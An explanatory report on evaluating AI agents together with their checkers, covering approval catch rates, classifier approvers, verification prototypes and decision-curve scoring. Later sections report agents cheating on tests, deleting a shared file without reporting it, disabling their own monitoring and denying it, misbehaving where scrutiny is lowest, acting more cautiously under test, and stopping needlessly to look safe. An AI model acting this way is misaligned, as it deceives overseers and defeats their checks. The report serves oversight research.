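| Separately trained answer selector | 31% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 |

Without training, the model responded in mostly the same way whatever the threshold. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, made it much more cautious, but the results varied so much between runs that none of the changes Terven and colleagues tested to the training method clearly helped. One difficulty is that the model can learn about the threshold only from groups of responses that include some abstentions. The method compares eight responses to the same question and reinforces those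 that score above the others. Raising the threshold lowers the score of every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount, so if all eight responses are answers, the differences between them stay the same.

The selector released more answers than the filter, and fewer of them were wrong. The selector is a second copy of the model, trained to predict whether a proposed answer is right, and it releases an answer only if the predicted probability is above the threshold. The filter does the same with the original model's own estimate, after an adjustment to improve calibration.

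The selector's advantage didn't fully carry over to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. It still beat the filter, but its average score was −0.012, so never answering would have been slightly better. Part of the shortfall came from automatic grading, which marked some valid answers as wrong. After a human reviewer partly corrected the grades, the score was −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA, so a housing office that bought such a system would have to recalibrate it on its own letters before relying on the threshold.

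## How would a safety evaluation that models the checker work?

A system that drafts letters can either answer or abstain. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running commands or editing files, can also ask a person for permission before acting. Counting an agent's harmful attempts doesn't show how much harm it would do, because the person might refuse the dangerous requests or approve everything without reading it.

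An evaluator can account for the human checker in seven steps, which combine measured catch rates, weights for the harm errors cause, and the kind of plot doctors use for diagnostic tests.

### The procedure

| Step | What it means for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Name the decision and the checker | Should a software team let the agent run commands, with busy developers approving its requests? |
| Sort errors by severity and visibility | Would the command delete a scratch file or a customer database, and could a reader tell from the request? |
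| Measure catch rates and false alarms for each sort | Plant errors of each sort, and audit a random sample of approved actions |
| State a range for each cost | Minutes per request, minutes per rejected action, lowest and highest plausible harm |
| Compare with the alternatives | No agent, an agent that nobody checks, and a person who checks every action |
| Plot net benefit | Catch rate on one axis, harm of an escaped error on the other, and the best policy marked at each point |
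| Report where the ranking changes | "Asking is better than acting unchecked if an escaped error costs more than 14 minutes" |

The description of the checker has to include workload, since a developer who reads five approval requests a day carefully may skim two hundred. It also has to cover actions that no one is asked to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

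Sorting errors by severity matters because a few of them can do most of the harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI model graded 41% as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe. If a significant incident is ten times as bad as a minor one, and a severe incident a hundred times as bad, the severe ones account for about 62% of the harm. A catch rate averaged over all incidents would mostly reflect how often checkers catch errors that do little harm. The reports are unverified and include only misbehaviour that a user noticed.

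Anthropic's severity scale for its own agent runs from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. A second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, because a deletion the user ordered is not the agent's error.

How visible a problem is to the user depends partly on how the agent words its request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically. In 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A catch rate measured with one style of request may therefore not apply to another.

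The evaluator should fix the cost ranges before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose a range to favour a particular system. The comparisons with no agent and with an unchecked agent serve as baselines, like the "treat none" and "treat all" lines on a decision curve.

### An agent that can act, ask or stop

In this invented example, two agents each attempt 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

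| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 2,000 | 200 |
| Harmful actions among them | 90 | 70 |
| Approver's catch rate | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful actions caught | 27 | 56 |
| Harmful actions the approver missed | 63 | 14 |
| Harmful actions the agent didn't ask about | 10 | 30 |
| Harms that escape | 73 | 44 |

P would score better than Q in a test of the agents alone, because it asks for approval for about 90 of its 100 harmful actions and Q for only about 70. But P's approver is overloaded. If each approver has 200 minutes, P's has six seconds per request and Q's has a minute. Only one in 22 of P's requests is for a harmful action, compared with about one in three of Q's. If P's approver could catch more than 62% of the harmful actions P asks about, fewer would get through with P than with Q.

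To score net benefit in minutes, suppose each harmless action saves a person one minute. Each action that the approver rejects, or on which the agent stops, loses ten minutes, because someone has to find out how far the agent got and finish the step. Also assume that approvers never reject harmless actions and that people working without an agent cause no harm of this kind.

| Policy | Harms that escape | Score if each harm costs 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 150 minutes | 300 minutes |
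|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, unchecked | 100 | 9,400 | 3,900 | −5,100 | −20,100 |
| P asks | 73 | 9,065 | 5,050 | −1,520 | −12,470 |
| Q asks | 44 | 8,920 | 6,500 | 2,540 | −4,060 |
| Q stops instead of asking | 30 | 7,620 | 5,970 | 3,270 | −1,230 |
| A person spends a minute on every action and catches 80% | 20 | −1,000 | −2,100 | −3,900 | −6,900 |
| No agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unchecked agent is best if the average harm is equivalent to losing less than about 14 minutes. Between 14 and about 98 minutes, Q should ask, and from 98 to 259 minutes it should stop on those 200 actions and leave them to a person. Above 259 minutes, the team is better off without an agent. P's requests are never the best policy. Checking everything carefully is always worse than having no agent, because it takes 10,000 minutes and the agent saves at most 9,900.

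These boundaries move with the catch rate. Q's requests are better than no checking when the harm of an escaped error is above:

10 + 200/(70 × catch rate)

The 10 is the time lost to a rejection, the 200 is the time spent reading requests, and the 70 is the number of harmful actions among Q's requests. The boundary is 14 minutes at a catch rate of 80%, 20 minutes at 30%, and 67 minutes at 5%. On the plot, the boundary curve rises steeply as the catch rate approaches zero, and readers can see which side of it their own team is on.

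Q could also choose between asking and stopping for each action. If it can estimate severity, it should ask about actions whose harm would amount to less than about 98 minutes and stop on worse ones, provided that the actions in both groups are about equally likely to be harmful.

### How often do people approve agents' requests?

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure measures the catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests that users reject. If 1% of requests are harmful, the 3% that users reject could include every harmful request or none of them.

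Anthropic measured the catch rate in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

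Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, and people protecting their own work may read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably have been harder to catch.

With a catch rate of 13.6% for both agents in the example, about 88 harms would escape from P and 90 from Q. Q's large advantage therefore depends on its approver catching 80%, far above the rate in this experiment. People seem to push back more on some kinds of request, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger. A team would have to plant errors in Q's requests to find out whether asking less often makes its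 approver more careful.

Surveys suggest that developers often review an agent's actions less carefully than its code. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that among developers who carefully review most or all AI-generated code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew about agent incidents were more likely to approve without close review, even after adjustment for how much they used agents, so an evaluator can't assume that warning people about the risks will raise the catch rate.

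Code reviewers also change their behaviour with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality. If the AI-written changes had improved, approving more of them with fewer comments would have been reasonable.

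Approval rates can also understate supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An evaluator should count a timely interruption as a catch.

### An AI model as the approver

Anthropic's auto mode uses an AI classifier to block risky actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

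At the rates from the earlier test, the classifier would let 17 harms escape and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions among the 10,000 actions in the example. With the same time values as before, and counting nothing for running the classifier, it would be better than Q's requests if an escaped harm counts as more than about 19 minutes, and better than having no agent if it counts as less than about 508. Ten minutes per block may be too high, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

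The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. This form of verification bias could make the classifier look better or worse than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards.

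Data from real use also favour the classifier, though less conclusively. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Existing prototypes

Several research systems already decide which AI outputs a person should check. They come close to the procedure above, but they either leave out the reviewer's mistakes or assume that the final check is always right.

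Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, had a small AI model question simulated patients, order tests and make a diagnosis. The same model then rated whether the evidence was sufficient, without seeing the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it. The system accepted the half of cases with the highest ratings and sent the rest to a clinician. On 551 acute cases built from hospital records, the model's diagnosis was right in 84% of all cases and 98.9% of accepted cases. The system sent 96.6% of the misdiagnoses to review.

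The system accepted 3 of the 88 misdiagnoses and sent the other 85 to clinicians. Whether those 85 do harm depends on the clinicians, whom the study didn't test. If they caught half, about 45 misdiagnoses would remain. Reviewing all 551 cases at the same catch rate would leave 44. The system therefore halves the number of reviews but leaves one or two more errors. The lighter workload would make up for those if it raised the clinicians' catch rate from 50% to 52%.

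Qiu and colleagues would let a hospital accept AI diagnoses automatically only if a test on its own cases shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses are right. If the test fails, the system uses five repeated runs per case, and if those fail too, clinicians review everything. They suggest choosing the settings with decision curve analysis and weights for different harms. They also recommend hiding the AI's diagnosis from the reviewer so that a wrong suggestion doesn't bias the review. Their cost figures include computing but not clinicians' time.

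Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, describe a system that checks an AI's classifications of notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. It accepts a classification only if the AI is confident, the symptoms support the category and the language poses no special risk. On 5,000 notes, the system accepted 72.3% of the classifications, and 84.4% of those were correct, compared with 71.5% of all classifications.

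Those percentages imply that accepted errors fell from about 1,425 to 564. The other 861 went to human review, where about 62% of the AI's classifications were wrong. Even if reviewers corrected all 861, 11% of the 5,000 notes would still have the wrong category, because nobody would look at the accepted notes. Better reviewers can't reduce that figure, so a hospital that found it too high would have to accept fewer notes automatically. Ali and colleagues have not yet tested the system with clinicians.

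The most direct attempt to set a catch rate in advance concerns citations. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI checker to score how well a cited passage supports a claim. They ran the checker on citations known to be bad, then set the score threshold to flag a chosen share of them, such as 90%. The method guarantees that catch rate on average for new errors of the same kind. It also shows in advance how much review will be needed. For two systems that summarise research, the 90% setting flagged about 3% and 6% of cited sentences.

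The guarantee failed when the errors were harder to detect. Goo and colleagues had set the threshold using irrelevant passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. When passages were relevant but didn't support the claim, the 90% setting caught only 37% of them, and a 98% setting caught 61%. Setting the threshold with harder examples restored the catch rate but gave people more flags to review.

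Goo and colleagues also used five AI checkers to assess the same citations and got error rates from about 3% to 18%. Much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. In a separate test, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the citations that people had judged sound. Anyone who publishes an error rate should therefore name the checker as well as the model.

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, include checking costs in the objective. Their program chooses among several cheap AI checkers, each of which can accept an answer, reject it or pass it to an expensive final check. The program learns which checker to use by minimising:

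λ × (score − truth)² + (1 − λ) × checking cost

The first term is the squared error from the Brier score, and λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to cost. The program also sends a random sample of accepted answers to the final check. It limits false acceptances and false rejections instead of putting prices on them, so it treats all wrong answers as equally serious. It also assumes that the final check is always right, which would poorly describe the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

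### Cheating and false reports

Agents sometimes cheat by finding a shortcut that passes a test without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

The rates don't show how many of these cheats a checker would notice. If checkers noticed 30% of Sol's cheats and none of Astra's, Sol would have fewer unnoticed cheats than Astra. For Neon to have fewer than Astra, checkers would have to notice more than 90% of Neon's cheats, even if they noticed none of Astra's. The published rates are therefore enough to rank models whose rates are far apart, as long as their cheats are about equally harmful.

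Gray Swan could measure visibility with material it already has by giving reviewers a mixture of honest and dishonest runs, with a realistic time limit, and counting how many of each they rejected. The result would probably depend on what the agent wrote about its own work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report, so a reviewer who read only the agent's reports would have seen nothing wrong.

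A false report is worse than a missing one because it can lead a suspicious reviewer to stop looking. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it. A checker also can't rely on asking the agent. In a government test of five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

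An evaluator can account for false reports by measuring their catch rate separately. Suppose Q's approver catches 80% of the harmful actions that Q describes honestly and 10% of those it describes falsely. If a quarter of the descriptions are false, the overall catch rate drops to 62.5% and the approver misses 56 harms instead of 44.

The practical remedy is to give the checker evidence that the agent didn't write. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. The classifier did worse on the set of real overreaching actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and the results of earlier commands.

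If an agent deliberately misbehaved where it expected the least scrutiny, averaging the catch rates for different kinds of error would overestimate how often the checker caught it. It would be safer to assume the lowest catch rate for any serious kind of error. This assumption can make every policy that uses the agent look bad, but it also shows the developer which kind of error needs a better check.

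Catching a cheat may not end the harm either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on AI agents that could see one another's work. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated anyway. If three agents who would not otherwise have cheated see a rejected cheat, about one of them will cheat. The repair cost of a caught error should then include the effort of catching the next one or the harm from missing it. When agents work in teams, an evaluator should measure the harm from the whole team's work instead of adding up the harm from single actions.

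### Checkers that share the agent's errors

Multiplying two checkers' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if their mistakes are independent, and often they aren't. Two independent checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%. Anthropic's experiment provides a rare measurement of how much mistakes overlap, because the human testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused only 6 of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. Adding the human check to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

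Copies of the same AI model can share errors even more closely. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt professional tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. Of the values on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. A checker that looked only for disagreement would have missed all of these errors. When Qiu and colleagues removed scans from the records of patients with liver cancer, repeated runs also often gave the same wrong diagnosis, because none of them had the missing scans.

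A checker built on the same model can still be useful if it has to look for evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave such a checker access to the source files and separate instructions to settle disagreements and to challenge points of agreement. Letting it correct the work raised average scores on five benchmarks by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Opus, compared with a single attempt. Giving the model the same files and tools without those instructions improved its choice of the best attempt by only about half as much.

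The evaluation would therefore test the whole chain of checks on the same errors and count how many get through. It may also help to divide the checking by what each checker knows. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Only the user knows that, so a short question about their intention might help more than a second reading of the command.

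### Agents that stop in order to look safe

An agent that stopped at every step would score perfectly on a count of harmful actions, but it would have no net benefit because people would have to do all the work. Asking people about every action wouldn't help either, as the careful check of all 10,000 actions showed.

Published error rates can hide the same effect even when no one intends to mislead. Qiu and colleagues tried their system on 274 cases from nine groups of specialties, where the small model was right only 48% of the time. Their test wrongly approved automatic acceptance 0% of the time, but only because it never approved it and sent every case to clinicians. They report both facts, but a table that gave only the 0% rate would make a system that was useless on these cases look flawless.

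If the evaluation penalizes escaped errors heavily enough and doesn't penalize delay, stopping always scores best, so the penalty for each stop has to be realistic.

Net benefit also doesn't detect an agent that is more cautious during a test than in ordinary use. Suppose Q asks about 2% of its actions in the test but only 1% in ordinary use, so it asks about 35 harmful actions instead of 70. With the same approver, 72 harms escape instead of 44. A team can check for this without knowing which actions are harmful by comparing how often the agent asks and stops in the test and in ordinary use. A drop could have an innocent cause, such as easier tasks, but it would justify a new audit.

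### Where the method doesn't fit

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon. The person who reads the answer may want to cause the harm. In that case, a higher catch rate is worse, because an expert who corrects the model's mistakes makes the result more dangerous. Society also would not want to count any benefit to that user. These tests therefore need a limit on what the model can do or who can use it, rather than a trade-off between benefit and harm.

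Tests of safeguards against misuse fit a little better, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests is a checker with a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. Gray Swan measures how often such safeguards fail under attack. But attackers choose their requests to defeat the filter, so its failure rate on a set of test requests doesn't predict how often it will fail in use. Anthropic partly addressed this by having Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. For catastrophic misuse, a single failure could also outweigh all the benefits.

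The method also works badly when the AI's behaviour affects the checker's judgement. Gray Swan tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering them). Often only the user reads the answer, and flattery works by making them less inclined to question it. If an evaluator planted a flattering answer and asked the user whether anything was wrong, the test would measure how persuasive the answer is as much as how well the user checks. An evaluator would learn more by comparing the decisions of people who used the system with those of people who didn't.
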